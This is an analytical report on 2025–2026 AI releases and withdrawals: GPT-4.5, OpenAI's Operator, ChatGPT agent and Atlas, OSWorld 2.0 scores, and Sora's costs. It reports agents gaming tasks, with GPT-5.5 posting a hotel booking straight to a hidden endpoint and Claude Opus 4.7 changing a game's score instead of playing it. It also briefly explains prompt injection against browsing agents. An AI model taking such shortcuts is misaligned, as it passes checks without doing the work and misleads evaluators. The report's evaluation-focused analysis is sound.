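OpenAI added GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT in May 2025, citing popular demand, and removed it in February 2026, four months before it removed GPT-4.5. In the API, however, GPT-4.1 remained available for at least a year longer than GPT-4.5. Developers who paid by the token had reason to prefer the cheaper GPT-4.1, while ChatGPT subscribers paid the same for either model, and some evidently kept choosing GPT-4.5.

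The only thing OpenAI has disclosed about how much people used GPT-4.5 is that it had "limited usage," a description of ChatGPT in 2026. By then the model was 15 months old, had several successors, and was available only to paying users who looked for it in the settings, so the phrase is weak evidence of demand in the spring of 2025.

### Low demand or scarce chips

OpenAI has never published the number of API calls to GPT-4.5 or the revenue from them. The early shutdown shows that the company saw a better use for the chips and staff that kept the model available. It does not by itself show that few developers wanted the model, because OpenAI could have made the same decision even if many did.

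Two situations could explain why OpenAI withdrew GPT-4.5 from the API. In the first, developers made plenty of calls, but each used so much chip time that even 90 cents a call was a poor return. If a GPT-4.5 call used 60 times the chip time of a GPT-4.1 call, then at 32 times the price it would bring in about half as much per chip-hour. A company short of chips would do better to sell GPT-4.1, however popular GPT-4.5 was. In the second, GPT-4.5 earned a good margin on each call, but too few developers used it for the revenue to justify maintaining it. OpenAI has not disclosed the chip time per call, so outsiders can't tell which explanation is right.

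The chip shortage is the best evidence for the first situation. Altman had said in February that OpenAI was out of GPUs, and a company spokesperson linked the withdrawal to building future models. A forum user paraphrased the explanation given by Kevin Weil, an OpenAI executive, as "we need those GPUs back". Chandrasekaran, an analyst interviewed by TechTarget, saw the API-only release of GPT-4.1 as a sign that OpenAI might be short of computing power.

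The evidence for weak demand is indirect. Sellers usually raise the price when a product is scarce and buyers are keen, and some developers were asking OpenAI to do that, but the company shut the model off instead. It may have expected too few buyers at $150 or more per million input tokens, or decided that no realistic price would make up for slower work on the next model.

GPT-4.5 may also have cost more to keep available than o1-pro because it was a separate model. OpenAI has said that o3-pro uses the same underlying model as o3 and thinks for longer. If o1-pro had the same relationship to o1, OpenAI could serve o1-pro's few customers on chips that were already running o1, while GPT-4.5 needed its own chips. But OpenAI still had to run GPT-4.5 for ChatGPT, so the extra cost of serving developers may have been modest, as one forum user pointed out. In ChatGPT, OpenAI could also limit how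 many messages each subscriber sent to GPT-4.5, which kept its use of chips predictable, and the model gave people a reason to pay $200 a month for Pro.

The cost of training should not have affected the decision, because OpenAI had already spent the money, but it shows how far the API was from paying for the model. Even if serving the model had cost nothing, OpenAI would have needed about 440 million calls at 90 cents each to recover $400 million, or more than three million calls a day over 137 days.

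### The argument over scaling

Many people in 2025 cared more about what GPT-4.5 implied for AI progress than about its sales. For years developers had relied on scaling laws, the observation that a model improves by a fairly steady amount each time its training compute is multiplied by a given factor. By late 2024, newspapers were reporting that the largest training runs had begun to produce disappointing results. Axios' *OpenAI debuts GPT-4.5, its biggest model yet* (2025) described diminishing returns from pretraining. Kahn's *OpenAI launches long-awaited GPT-4.5* (Fortune, 2025) reported that the model's capabilities already lagged behind competitors'. When GPT-5 followed in August, apparently with less pretraining than GPT-4.5, some observers concluded that scaling was over.

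GPT-4.5's scores suggest that pretraining was still improving models. It beat GPT-4o by 23 points on science questions and answered far more factual questions correctly. Better post-training may explain some of the gain, but GPT-4.5 would probably not have gained so much factual knowledge without the extra pretraining.

The scores and the price do support the narrower claim that more pretraining was an expensive way to improve a model in early 2025. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) explains why with illustrative figures of $200 million for pretraining and $2 million for post-training. Tripling pretraining would add $400 million, while tripling post-training would add $4 million and, Epoch AI argues, improve the model at least as much with the new reasoning methods. A developer could also cut pretraining tenfold, add reasoning training, and get the same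 performance for $22 million instead of $202 million. Epoch AI calls the tenfold figure rough because it comes from limited data and varies from test to test.

On this account, GPT-5 very likely used less computing in its final training run than GPT-4.5, even though OpenAI had historically used about 100 times as much training compute for each numbered generation as for the one before. OpenAI could have given GPT-4.5 a large amount of reasoning training, but that would have meant running many experiments on a slow and expensive model while Anthropic was ahead in coding and customers were waiting for a GPT-5. Epoch AI suspects that GPT-4.5 began as an attempt at GPT-5. OpenAI had not lost faith in computing, since its total spending on research computing kept rising, from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025.

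GPT-5 also undercut the idea that AI progress had stalled. Epoch AI found large improvements both from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and from GPT-4 to GPT-5 on the benchmarks that were prominent when each model came out. Choosing benchmarks this way makes progress easier to find, but a real stall would still have shown up.

Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* adds a shortage of chips to the reasons for the pause. A run 100 times the size of GPT-4's would need about 10²⁷ operations and at least 200,000 chips, and OpenAI had roughly 500,000 in all at the time. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer that using around half of them for three months "would be pretty irresponsible", because OpenAI also needed chips to serve users and run experiments. He believes OpenAI saw GPT-4.5 as a disaster because Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller Anthropic model, was better at coding. Bob McGrew, OpenAI's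 former chief research officer, wrote that pretraining "isn't dead" and would become attractive again once the easy gains from reasoning ran out. The Transformer article relies heavily on Epoch AI's work, so the two are far from independent sources.

Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, is harder to reconcile with the optimists' view. According to Transformer, its pretraining used more data than any other model's, but testers did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University thinks xAI tried to "brute force" its way to a result and lacked the better training methods its rivals were developing. That is plausible, but diminishing returns would have produced the same outcome, and one model from a different company is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

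Epoch AI predicted in September 2025 that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5, because post-training was growing so fast that it would soon use as much compute as pretraining. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra a year later but does not publish its training compute, so the prediction can only be checked against outside estimates. Astra's heavy compute use in ChatGPT doesn't show whether the prediction was right, because even a fairly small model can use a lot of compute when it reasons at length.

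## Operator, ChatGPT agent and Atlas, January 2025 to August 2026

On 6 January 2025, Sam Altman wrote on his blog that "we may see the first AI agents" join the workforce that year and materially change what companies produce, according to NDTV's *AI Agents In Workforce This Year?* (2025). Newport recalls in *Why Didn’t AI “Join the Workforce” in 2025?* that Kevin Weil, OpenAI's chief product officer, soon said ChatGPT would start doing things in the real world for its users, such as filling out paperwork and booking hotel rooms.

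Altman had hedged his forecast with "may" and "first", so a few agents that changed the output of a few companies would have satisfied it, and agents that write software arguably did. Weil's examples, which are easier to check, depended on computer-use agents, AI systems that complete tasks for a user by reading the screen, clicking and typing. OpenAI launched three such products in 2025: Operator in January, ChatGPT agent in July and the Atlas browser in October. By August 2026 it had closed Operator and Atlas as separate products, and ChatGPT agent had lost most of its users.

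### How a computer-use agent works

A program normally orders groceries or books a table through an API, and a developer has to write code for each service's API. Many services have no API that outsiders can use, but almost all have a website. A computer-use agent uses the website as a person would, so one model can in principle operate any of these services.

OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025) describes the model behind Operator. It combined GPT-4o's ability to interpret images with reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards successful attempts. Suppose a user asks it to order bananas from a grocery site. The agent then repeats these steps:

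1. The software takes a screenshot of the browser and gives it to the model, along with the request and the earlier screenshots and actions.
2. The model writes out its reasoning about what the page shows, how far the task has got and what to do next.
3. The model chooses an action, such as clicking on a certain point, scrolling or typing "bananas".
4. The software performs the action with a virtual mouse and keyboard.
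5. The software takes a new screenshot, and the loop starts again.

The loop stops when the model decides it has finished or needs the user. OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* (2025) lists when Operator handed control back. Users had to enter their own passwords and payment details and solve CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep out bots. Operator took no screenshots while they did. It was also supposed to ask for approval before submitting an order or sending an email, and on email and financial sites the user had to watch it work. OpenAI trained it to refuse banking transactions altogether.

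These rules limited the damage a mistake could do, but they required the user to stay at the computer. Someone who has to log in, watch and approve an order may save little time compared with placing it themselves. The process is also slow, because a large model must examine a new image at every step, even those a person does in a second.

Attackers can also hide text in a web page that tells the agent to do something its user never asked for, a trick known as prompt injection. In an early internal test, OpenAI found that the model recognized all but one of these attempts. A second model also watched the screen and could pause the work. Missing one attempt is a respectable result for a prototype, but it is less reassuring for an agent that reads someone's email every day, because attackers can keep trying.

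### Operator

OpenAI released Operator on 23 January 2025 as a research preview, available only to ChatGPT Pro subscribers in the United States. Pro's estimated revenue implied about 125,000 subscribers worldwide, so Operator's possible audience was probably smaller than that. Platformer's *OpenAI launches its agent* reports that OpenAI planned to offer Operator to developers within weeks and to Plus subscribers within months. On stage, Altman and three colleagues had it shop for groceries on Instacart, look for concert tickets on StubHub and book a restaurant through OpenTable. All three companies were launch partners, as were DoorDash, Uber and Priceline.

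Other developers already had something similar to Operator when it launched, though Platformer called it the most ambitious launch of an AI agent so far. Willison (2025), in *Introducing Operator*, thought the interface looked very much like the computer-use demonstration Anthropic had published in October 2024, and Google had shown its own prototype, Project Mariner, that December. Instacart's chief product officer praised Operator in OpenAI's announcement for making grocery orders "incredibly easy", but Instacart stood to gain from those orders. OpenAI warned that Operator had trouble with slideshows and calendars.

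OpenAI published scores on three tests. OSWorld consists of short tasks on a full desktop computer, WebArena uses copies of shopping sites, forums and similar sites, and WebVoyager uses live sites such as Amazon and Google Maps.

| Test | Operator's model | Best earlier computer-use agent | Best earlier web-only agent | Humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 38.1% | 22.0% | none listed | 72.4% |
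| WebArena | 58.1% | 36.2% | 57.1% | 78.2% |
| WebVoyager | 87.0% | 56.0% | 87.0% | none listed |

Operator's model was much better than earlier agents that worked from screenshots. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model in Anthropic's demonstration, had scored 14.9% on OSWorld from screenshots alone, according to LLM Stats' *OSWorld Screenshot-only*. But on the web tests, Operator's model only matched or barely beat agents built for browsers, and on desktop tasks it did about half as well as people.

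The same post also lists results from ten attempts at each of eight prompts, and these results are closer to what a subscriber would have experienced. The agent succeeded every time at looking up bears on Britannica, making a shopping list in the to-do app Todoist and building a Spotify playlist. It succeeded nine times at finding a deal on a particular soda, four times at formatting a text in an unfamiliar web editor, and three times at finding a Seattle townhouse that met a list of requirements. Across all eight prompts, it succeeded in 57 of 80 attempts (71%).

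OpenAI chose the prompts to illustrate strengths and weaknesses, so 71% is not an estimate of how often Operator worked for its users. Ten attempts per prompt is also a small sample. An agent that succeeds on 74% of attempts will get ten out of ten about 5% of the time.

Two of the prompts asked for a London concert hall for 150 people, with parking and wheelchair access, for under £90 an hour. The agent succeeded three times out of ten with the vaguer prompt, and eight times out of ten with the one that gave the exact hours and told it to look in the site's filters. A user who knows the site well enough to write the better prompt could probably have found the hall without help.

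On 17 July 2025 OpenAI built Operator into ChatGPT as "agent mode" and said the separate site would close within weeks. Operator had existed under its own name for less than six months. OpenAI had planned from the start to replace the preview with a successor, so the closure does not by itself show that Operator had failed.

### ChatGPT agent

ChatGPT agent reached far more people. OpenAI presented it as a way to hand over whole tasks, such as building a financial model or buying the ingredients for a dinner party. The Information reported usage figures from one unnamed person with knowledge of the effort. Weekly use peaked at four million paying subscribers around the launch and was below one million a few months later.

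At the agent's peak, ChatGPT had 680 million weekly users, 35 million of whom paid. The agent reached about 11% of paying users, or 0.6% of all users. After its use fell, it reached less than 3% of paying users.

OpenAI wanted 10% of ChatGPT's weekly users to use the agent. If that meant paying users, the target was 3.5 million, and the agent passed it in its best week. If it meant all users, the target was 68 million, almost twice the number of people paying for ChatGPT, and the agent missed it by a factor of 17. The Information lists the goal as missed, so OpenAI probably meant all users and expected to offer the agent for free at some point. It may also have meant use that lasted beyond the launch.

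Weekly figures understate how many people use a product they need only occasionally, and few people book hotels or plan dinner parties every week. If all four million people from the peak week had kept using the agent once a month, spread evenly, about 920,000 would have used it in any given week, which also fits "below one million". But a tool that subscribers use 12 times a year gives them little reason to keep paying $20 a month, and curiosity about the launch explains the fall at least as well.

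OpenAI also halved the revenue it expected from selling agents in 2025, to $1.4 billion. The forecast probably covered more than ChatGPT agent, because OpenAI also offered coding and research agents.

OpenAI's original forecast of about $2.8 billion may have depended on the expensive agents the press reported in March. Reaching it would take about 11,700 agents sold for a full year at $20,000 a month, or about 117,000 at $2,000 a month. If OpenAI had counted on those sales, it might have halved the forecast because it never launched those plans, regardless of how ChatGPT agent did. Still, OpenAI set both the revenue forecast and the usage goal itself, so the two misses are harder to dismiss than a failure to meet an outsider's hopes.

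According to The Information's source, people did not quite know what to do with a general-purpose agent that used a browser. The newsletter connects this to a wider problem, that ChatGPT users often did not realize what it could do, such as diagnose a dying plant from a photograph. The Decoder's *ChatGPT Agent reportedly lost 75% of its users* adds that some subscribers did not know the agent existed. It also says that slowness, unreliability and security problems made things worse.

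The Decoder's writer also blames the name. ChatGPT could already browse the web and write code when a question required it, and OpenAI had described its Deep Research feature as an agent months earlier. ChatGPT agent's only real difference was its virtual browser, and nothing in the name referred to it.

The agent's unclear purpose is hard to separate from its poor reliability. Subscribers had learned what ChatGPT was good for by trying things, and a failed attempt took only a minute. When an agent spends half an hour on a task and gets it wrong, people are less willing to keep experimenting and find out where it works. Better marketing would have persuaded more people to try the agent, but it would not have kept those who had watched it fail.

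OpenAI turned to narrower agents, such as Shopping Research, which recommends products. The Decoder takes this as an admission that AI models do not yet generalize well. That may be right, since an agent that does one thing is easier to test and improve. But it is also easier to explain to customers, so the change does not show whether OpenAI was more concerned about poor generalization or about customers not understanding its product.

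In January 2026 The Decoder wrote that OpenAI seemed ready to end ChatGPT agent. It is unclear whether the company ever formally closed it, but OpenAI has since put the same abilities into other products. By September 2026 it offered computer use through Codex and ChatGPT Work.

### Atlas

With Atlas, OpenAI tried to put an agent in the web browser, where people already do much of their work. Atlas was a Mac browser built around ChatGPT that could also carry out tasks for the user. OpenAI launched it in October 2025 and announced in July 2026 that it planned to shut it down on 9 August.

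BGR's *OpenAI Has Already Discontinued Its Controversial ChatGPT Atlas Browser* (2026) reports that James Sun of OpenAI explained the decision by saying that asking people to change browser had proved much harder than building the features into the browser they already used. He added that OpenAI's strengths were its models and agents, not browsers.

Browser market share supports Sun's account. Google Chrome's share rose from 66.7% in March 2026 to 69.65% in June, according to figures from the research firm Statcounter cited by Hindustan Times. Statcounter counted Atlas under "other". People who switch browsers have to move their passwords and bookmarks and change their habits, and on an office computer they may need permission. In return, Atlas offered an agent that most people had not yet learned to use.

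But Atlas was also hard to adopt. OpenAI never released the Windows, iPhone and Android versions it had promised, so most computer users could not have switched to it. Meanwhile, Google was adding its Gemini model to Chrome, including a feature that browses on the user's behalf, and Chrome users did not have to switch browsers.

OpenAI also had other uses for its money and staff. In March 2026 Fidji Simo, a senior OpenAI executive, told teams to cut back on side projects, and the company closed its Sora video app soon afterwards. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI is shutting down its ChatGPT Atlas browser*, describes the Atlas closure as more a reshuffle than a retreat from browsing. OpenAI was combining ChatGPT, Codex and Atlas in one desktop program, with a built-in browser that can log in to accounts and a second browser on OpenAI's servers for agents to use. The company also released an extension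 that brings ChatGPT into Chrome.

Sun said that most of the people building the new products had worked on Atlas, and that the products would focus on work and leave out some Atlas features. Of the three releases, Atlas is the clearest case of slow integration. OpenAI kept the agent and its developers but no longer required users to switch browsers.

### How small errors add up

Operator's model could click a button or fill in a form quite reliably and still fail at a whole task, because a long task gives it many chances to go wrong. Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability p, that the steps are independent, and that one wrong step ruins the result. It then completes a task of n steps with probability

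P = pⁿ

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 74% of 30-step tasks and 4% of 318-step tasks.

| Success at each step | 30 steps | 100 steps | 318 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 74% | 37% | 4% |
| 99.5% | 86% | 61% | 20% |
| 99.9% | 97% | 90% | 73% |

*OSWorld 2.0* (2026) is a successor to the OSWorld test from XLANG Lab at the University of Hong Kong. Claude Opus 4.7 took an average of 318 steps per task on it, compared with about 30 on the original test.

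Real agents can do better than this model predicts, because they can notice a mistake and go back. If an agent that gets 99% of steps right catches half of its errors, it does as well as the 99.5% agent, and its chance of success over 318 steps rises from 4% to 20%. Agents can also do worse, because one mistake can lead to others. An agent that copies the wrong amount from a receipt may go on to enter it in every later form.

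The scores suggest that the second effect matters. Claude Opus 4.8 completed 83.5% of tasks on OSWorld-Verified, a revised version of the original test. At 30 steps per task, that implies a success rate of about 99.4% per step. On *OSWorld 2.0* the same model took about 190 steps per task when it made one move at a time. At the same success rate per step, it would have completed 32% of the tasks, but it completed 18.5%. The calculation is approximate because it uses average step counts, but long tasks seem to be harder than their length alone would make them.

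Agents also rarely correct themselves. *OSWorld 2.0* reports that they spent less than 7% of their effort on recovering from errors and repairing them. To try to fix this, *LongHorizon-Harness* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) divides the work between three copies of a model. One plans the next piece of work, one carries it out, and one inspects the result without being able to change it. The planner works from a record that contains only facts the inspector has confirmed.

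With this arrangement, the model Qwen 3.7-Plus completed nine of the *OSWorld 2.0* tasks (8.3%), up from three (2.8%). On a subset of about 35 tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 went from 20.0% to 34.3%, or about five more tasks. Ma and colleagues also let the planner send some work through a command line, so checking may not account for all of Qwen's gain. The results still suggest that some failures came from how developers had organized the agents, and that developers could reduce those failures without waiting for a better model.

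### Long office tasks in 2026

*OSWorld 2.0* is the best available evidence on whether agents can do the kind of work that Altman and Weil described. Its 108 tasks are based on real work and take a skilled person a median of 1.6 hours. In one task, the agent has to submit an expense claim. It must read the company's guide, use an old web portal, find the right amounts in messy receipts, match them with emails and bank records, and respond to a message that arrives halfway through. It should also ask the user about an inconsistency in the evidence.

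The test's two scores give very different impressions. Tasks have about 27 checkpoints on average. Epoch AI explains that the partial score is the average share of checkpoints an agent passes, while the full score is the percentage of tasks in which it passes all of them. An agent that fills in the whole expense claim but enters the wrong total can get a high partial score for that task but no credit toward the full score.

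In June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 had the best full score, 20.6%, with a partial score of 54.8%. Completion fell as tasks got longer. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20% to 24% of the tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes, but none that take more than 163 minutes. The agents typically lost track of requirements, missed new information, guessed when they should have asked the user, and did not check their work.

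XLANG Lab concludes that basic clicking was not the problem. Steelman Labs disagrees in *Computer use is far from solved* (2026), because the models often avoided the screen. To book a hotel suite, GPT-5.5 found the web address that receives the site's bookings and sent the reservation there directly. Claude Opus 4.7 changed the score of a game instead of playing it. Steelman Labs argues that the models work around the interface because they are bad at using it, and that the workarounds waste computing power.

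Steelman sells a separate system for controlling the mouse, so it has an interest in this diagnosis. But its examples are real, and they complicate the lab's conclusion because an agent that avoids clicking will make few clicking errors. Real websites may also block such shortcuts. Better clicking, however, would not help an agent that had missed an email or forgotten a requirement. Accuracy on screen has since improved. On ScreenSpot-Pro, a test of finding the right element on a crowded screen, the score rose from 76.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 92.7% for GPT-6 Astra, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.

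Scores on *OSWorld 2.0* rose quickly in the second half of 2026, but they are hard to compare. XLANG Lab changed the tasks and grading in August, OpenAI and Google report results on a subset that works without internet access, and Anthropic modified the tasks and grading when it tested Claude Fable 5.1. The figures below come from *OSWorld 2.0* by Snorkel AI, a data company that helped develop the test, and from Steel.dev, a vendor that tracks published results.

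| System | Who ran the test | Full score | Partial score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 (June) | XLANG Lab | 20.6% | 54.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Snorkel AI | 27.3% | 62.7% |
| Simular Sai | Simular AI | 28.3% | 73.0% |
| Claude Opus 5, lower result | Snorkel AI | 31.4% | 68.3% |
| Claude Opus 5, higher result | Snorkel AI | 44.3% | 77.7% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | Meta | 32.0% | 66.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (modified test) | Anthropic | 41.7% | 77.9% |
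| GPT-6 Astra (offline subset) | OpenAI | none given | 72.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (offline subset) | Google | none given | 69.2% |

Snorkel AI lists two results for Claude Opus 5 at the same setting without explaining the difference, which may come from the August changes. The best full score either roughly doubled after June or rose by about half, depending on which result is right. Astra's 72.6% is a partial score. Other systems with partial scores between 67% and 73% completed roughly 28% to 39% of the tasks, so Astra's full score is probably in or near that range.

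Astra is also faster. OpenAI estimates that it takes about 40 minutes per task, compared with 75 for GPT-5.6 Sol and a median of 96 for humans. Slowness was one of the complaints about ChatGPT agent, but it may no longer be a problem on long tasks.

An agent can score higher and still cost a buyer more than it saves. Suppose a firm has 100 such tasks, each taking an employee 1.6 hours at $50 an hour, or 160 hours in total. Simular reports that its agent costs $15.70 per task and completes 28% of them. If an employee spends 20 minutes checking each result and redoes every failed task in full, the firm spends 33 hours on checking and 115 on redoing. It saves about 12 hours, worth about $600, but pays $1,570 for the agent.

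With the same costs, the firm would break even if the agent completed about 40% of the tasks, close to the highest full scores in the table. The break-even rate would be lower if employees could finish a failed task from where the agent stopped, and higher if they missed an error. The most expensive agents do much worse on this measure. In June, Claude Opus 4.8 cost about $72 per task attempted, or about $350 per task completed.

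The firm in the example has no reason to buy an agent that completes 20% of its tasks but good reason to buy one that completes 60%. Sales of a general computer-use agent could therefore stay low through years of steady improvement and then rise quickly.

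## Releases that their makers withdrew or restricted in 2026

OpenAI closed the Sora app a few months before it closed the Atlas browser. It moved Atlas's agent into other products but kept no part of the Sora app on sale. Sora takes a typed description and, within a few minutes, generates a video clip of ten seconds or more. OpenAI launched the app on 30 September 2025. It showed the clips in a scrolling feed like TikTok's, and people could scan their faces to appear in them. According to Michigan Public's *OpenAI pulls the plug on Sora* (2026), OpenAI wanted the attention, and possibly the advertising money, that short videos bring to TikTok and YouTube.

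On 24 March 2026 OpenAI announced that it would shut Sora down. Its *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* (2026) gives 26 April as the last day of the app and website and 24 September as the last day of the API. The API date is exactly six months after the announcement, which is OpenAI's standard minimum notice, so the extra five months are not evidence that developers were keener than the app's users.

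### What people downloaded and what they paid

The app ran only on Apple devices and new users needed an invitation, yet it topped Apple's App Store after four days and passed a million downloads after five, faster than ChatGPT had, according to Broderick and Bumas in *OpenAI’s Sora 2 started off scorching hot. Things have slowed down since*. Nearly all the published download and sales figures are estimates by the firm Appfigures. The table takes downloads up to January from Neowin's *OpenAI's Sora app loses its steam*, February's from iAfrica, and spending from ContentGrip's *OpenAI’s Sora app hits a wall after early success*.

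| Month | Downloads | Spending in the app |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 (one day) | 0.5 million | not reported |
| October | 2.5 million | not reported |
| November | 3.2 million | not reported |
| December | 2.2 million | $540,000 |
| January 2026 | 1.2 million | $367,000 |
| February | 1.1 million | not reported |

iAfrica puts the November peak slightly higher, at 3.3 million. The December figure is less certain. Broderick and Bumas also use Appfigures, but they count 1.5 million downloads on Apple devices and 1.7 million on Android, a million more than Neowin. Appfigures may have revised its estimate. On Neowin's numbers, downloads fell by about a third in December and by almost half in January. On the other count they held steady through December and then dropped by more than 60%. Even the higher count was far behind TikTok's 18 million downloads that month.

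iAfrica reports that the Sora app earned an estimated $2.1 million over its lifetime from in-app purchases, mostly of credits for making more videos. That is about 20 cents per download. Some reports give $1.4 million instead, and PetaPixel's *The Sora Embarrassment is a Reflection of OpenAI’s Juvenile Culture* (2026) calls that all Sora ever made. The $1.4 million was the Appfigures total up to January, so the two figures are consistent if the app kept earning about $350,000 a month until OpenAI announced the closure.

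In *OpenAI's Sora Reportedly Burns $1 Million A Day*, de Boer gives a peak of 6.1 million downloads in November without citing a source. Neowin's figures for September, October and November add up to 6.2 million, so someone may have mistaken the running total for one month's downloads. If so, the 82% fall de Boer reports compares all downloads through November with those in February alone.

Download counts don't show how many people kept using Sora. Kotaku, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that daily users peaked at 1 million and then fell below 500,000. The Journal's figures came from Similarweb, which estimates web and app traffic. Another firm, Sensor Tower, estimated that Sora had 4.7 million monthly users in March 2026, according to Bloomberg's *The AI Video Apps Gaining Ground After OpenAI’s Sora Shutdown* (2026). If both estimates are about right, the average monthly user opened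 Sora on about three days a month at most.

The videos also lost their audience on other platforms. Broderick and Bumas report that only 20 YouTube videos with a Sora hashtag reached a million views in the first half of December, and that some accounts that had drawn millions of views by reposting Sora clips stopped after a few weeks.

### A million dollars a day, or fifteen million

The lower estimate of Sora's cost comes from one unnamed person who spoke to the Journal. Kotaku quotes the newspaper as reporting that Sora "was losing roughly a million dollars a day". The Decoder's *OpenAI's Sora burned a million dollars a day* and other articles reported that loss as a cost. The two amounts are nearly equal if only in-app purchases are counted as revenue, since those brought in only about $12,000 a day.

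If Sora lost a constant $1 million a day, it would have lost $175 million between its launch and the closure announcement, more than 80 times what users spent in the app. The daily loss was probably larger in the autumn, when the app had twice as many users.

The $2.1 million also leaves out ChatGPT subscriptions, which were probably Sora's largest source of income. *OpenAI Exits Video Generation* reports that most of Sora's revenue came from subscribers. Free users of the app could make about five ten-second videos a day, Plus subscribers could make longer ones, and Pro subscribers got a better model and clips of up to 25 seconds. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many people subscribed for the videos. To cover $1 million a day, about 1.5 million people would have had to pay for Plus solely because of Sora, more than used the app daily even at its peak. If the Journal's source had already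 counted a share of subscription income, serving Sora cost more than $1 million a day.

The higher estimate is a calculation that Forbes published in November 2025. OpenAI declined to comment on it, as Gülen (2025), in *OpenAI reportedly burning $15M a day to power Sora video app*, notes. Windows Central's *OpenAI reportedly hemorrhages $15 million/day on AI slop videos* gives the steps:

- Cost of one ten-second video: 40 minutes of chip time at just under $2 an hour, or about $1.30
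- Videos per day: 4.5 million users × 25% × 10 videos = 11.3 million
- Cost per day: 11.3 million × $1.30 = almost $15 million

The figure for the cost per video came from Deepak Mathivanan, an analyst at the investment firm Cantor Fitzgerald, and it is plausible. OpenAI charged developers $1 for the same clip, so it was probably selling API access at about cost.

The number of videos is the weak part of Forbes's estimate. Forbes assumed that a quarter of 4.5 million users, about 1.1 million people, each posted ten videos a day. Similarweb never counted that many people on the app in a day, even including those who only watched. The 4.5 million was itself an estimate of downloads by the end of October, and Appfigures had counted 3 million by then. If a million daily users had each made the five free videos, the bill would have been $6.5 million a day. OpenAI may have allowed more free videos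 in the first weeks, but in few apps does everyone use up the allowance.

The lower estimate fits the user numbers better. At $1.30 each, $1 million a day pays for about 770,000 videos, or one or two for each of the app's fewer than 500,000 daily users.

On 30 October Bill Peebles, who led Sora at OpenAI, said that "the economics are currently completely unsustainable". Gülen treats this as apparent confirmation of the $15 million a day, but Peebles could have said the same if the figure were $1 million. When OpenAI closed the app, news outlets repeated the Forbes estimate as if it were a measurement. PetaPixel compared $15 million a day with $1.4 million in revenue, and IBTimes UK's *Why Is OpenAI Pulling The Plug On 'Creepy' App Sora?* (2026) reproduced a post on X that claimed $10 million to $15 million. PetaPixel's comparison overstates the cost, because it uses a doubtful estimate from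 the app's busiest weeks, and understates the revenue, because it counts only revenue up to January.

### Why OpenAI closed Sora

Even the lower estimate is more than $2 a day per daily user, or over $60 a month, three times the price of Plus. According to Windows Central, Altman had said in the autumn that advertising could not pay for Sora's computing and had suggested combining ads with high charges for the heaviest users. Without such charges, a more popular Sora would have lost more money. Sora had the same problem as ChatGPT Pro in January 2025, except that most Sora users paid nothing.

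OpenAI said it was closing the app to free up computing power for other work. It told Axios, in *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app*, that it wanted to concentrate its staff and computing power, and that Sora's researchers would work on simulating the physical world for robotics. Altman said in a podcast interview that the company needed its computing power for its next models and the agents they would power. "It's always about compute," he added, according to TheWrap's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI and Disney Are Still in Talks About Collaborating*. A week before the announcement, Fidji Simo had ordered cuts to side projects in favor of coding and business users, according to Axios' *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality* (2026).

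There is independent support for the account that OpenAI closed Sora to change its focus, although executives often describe failures this way. *OpenAI Exits Video Generation* reports that before announcing the closure, OpenAI moved Sora's computing capacity to a new model, code-named Spud, which was to run its coding and business products. The company also canceled the training of its next video model, which saved chips whose cost may not be included in the reported daily loss.

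The product team was still improving Sora days before OpenAI ended it. OpenAI added longer and sharper videos to the API on 12 March, according to its change log (TechInformed, 2026), and an editor to the app on 19 March. It would have had little reason to build either if it had been winding Sora down for lack of users, so the decision to end it was probably sudden.

OpenAI also gave up a deal with Disney, which had agreed in December 2025 to license more than 200 characters for use in Sora and to invest $1 billion in OpenAI. The deal ended when the app did, and a source told Axios that no money had changed hands. The investment would have been far larger than the app's $2.1 million of in-app revenue, but OpenAI could do without it because it had just announced $110 billion of new investment.

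OpenAI had a better use for the chips partly because Anthropic had shown how much coding agents could earn. OpenAI missed several monthly sales targets in early 2026 as Anthropic gained ground among programmers and businesses, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026). If coding agents had been selling badly everywhere, OpenAI might have kept its loss-making video app for longer while waiting for video to get cheaper. Mathivanan expected the cost of a clip to fall to a fifth within about a year.

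Hollywood studios and unions also objected to Sora's use of their characters and actors, and Axios points out that closing the app removed a category of legal risk before OpenAI's planned stock-market listing. Sora was no longer the best video generator, either. Its stronger version ranked 19th on a list by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, behind models from ByteDance, Kling, xAI and Google. Kling's app had 7.8 million monthly users in March, compared with Sora's 4.7 million, according to Sensor Tower. Some people who left Sora may have gone on making AI videos elsewhere.

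But users left months before OpenAI took away the app's chips. Cost explains why OpenAI could not afford to wait for the app to recover, but not why half of its daily users had already stopped opening a free app.

### Mythos and Fable

In the spring of 2026, Anthropic offered its strongest model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to selected partners because it judged the model too dangerous to sell to everyone. According to Jon Keegan of Sherwood News, Anthropic warned in May that Mythos had rapidly found thousands of vulnerabilities in widely used software. An attacker could use such a model to break into systems before their owners had repaired them.

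On 9 June Anthropic released two successors, according to DW. Claude Fable 5 was for the general public and had safeguards that limited what it would do in cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5 went to the partners in Glasswing, the restricted-access group, according to The Tech Outlook's *Anthropic suspends access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

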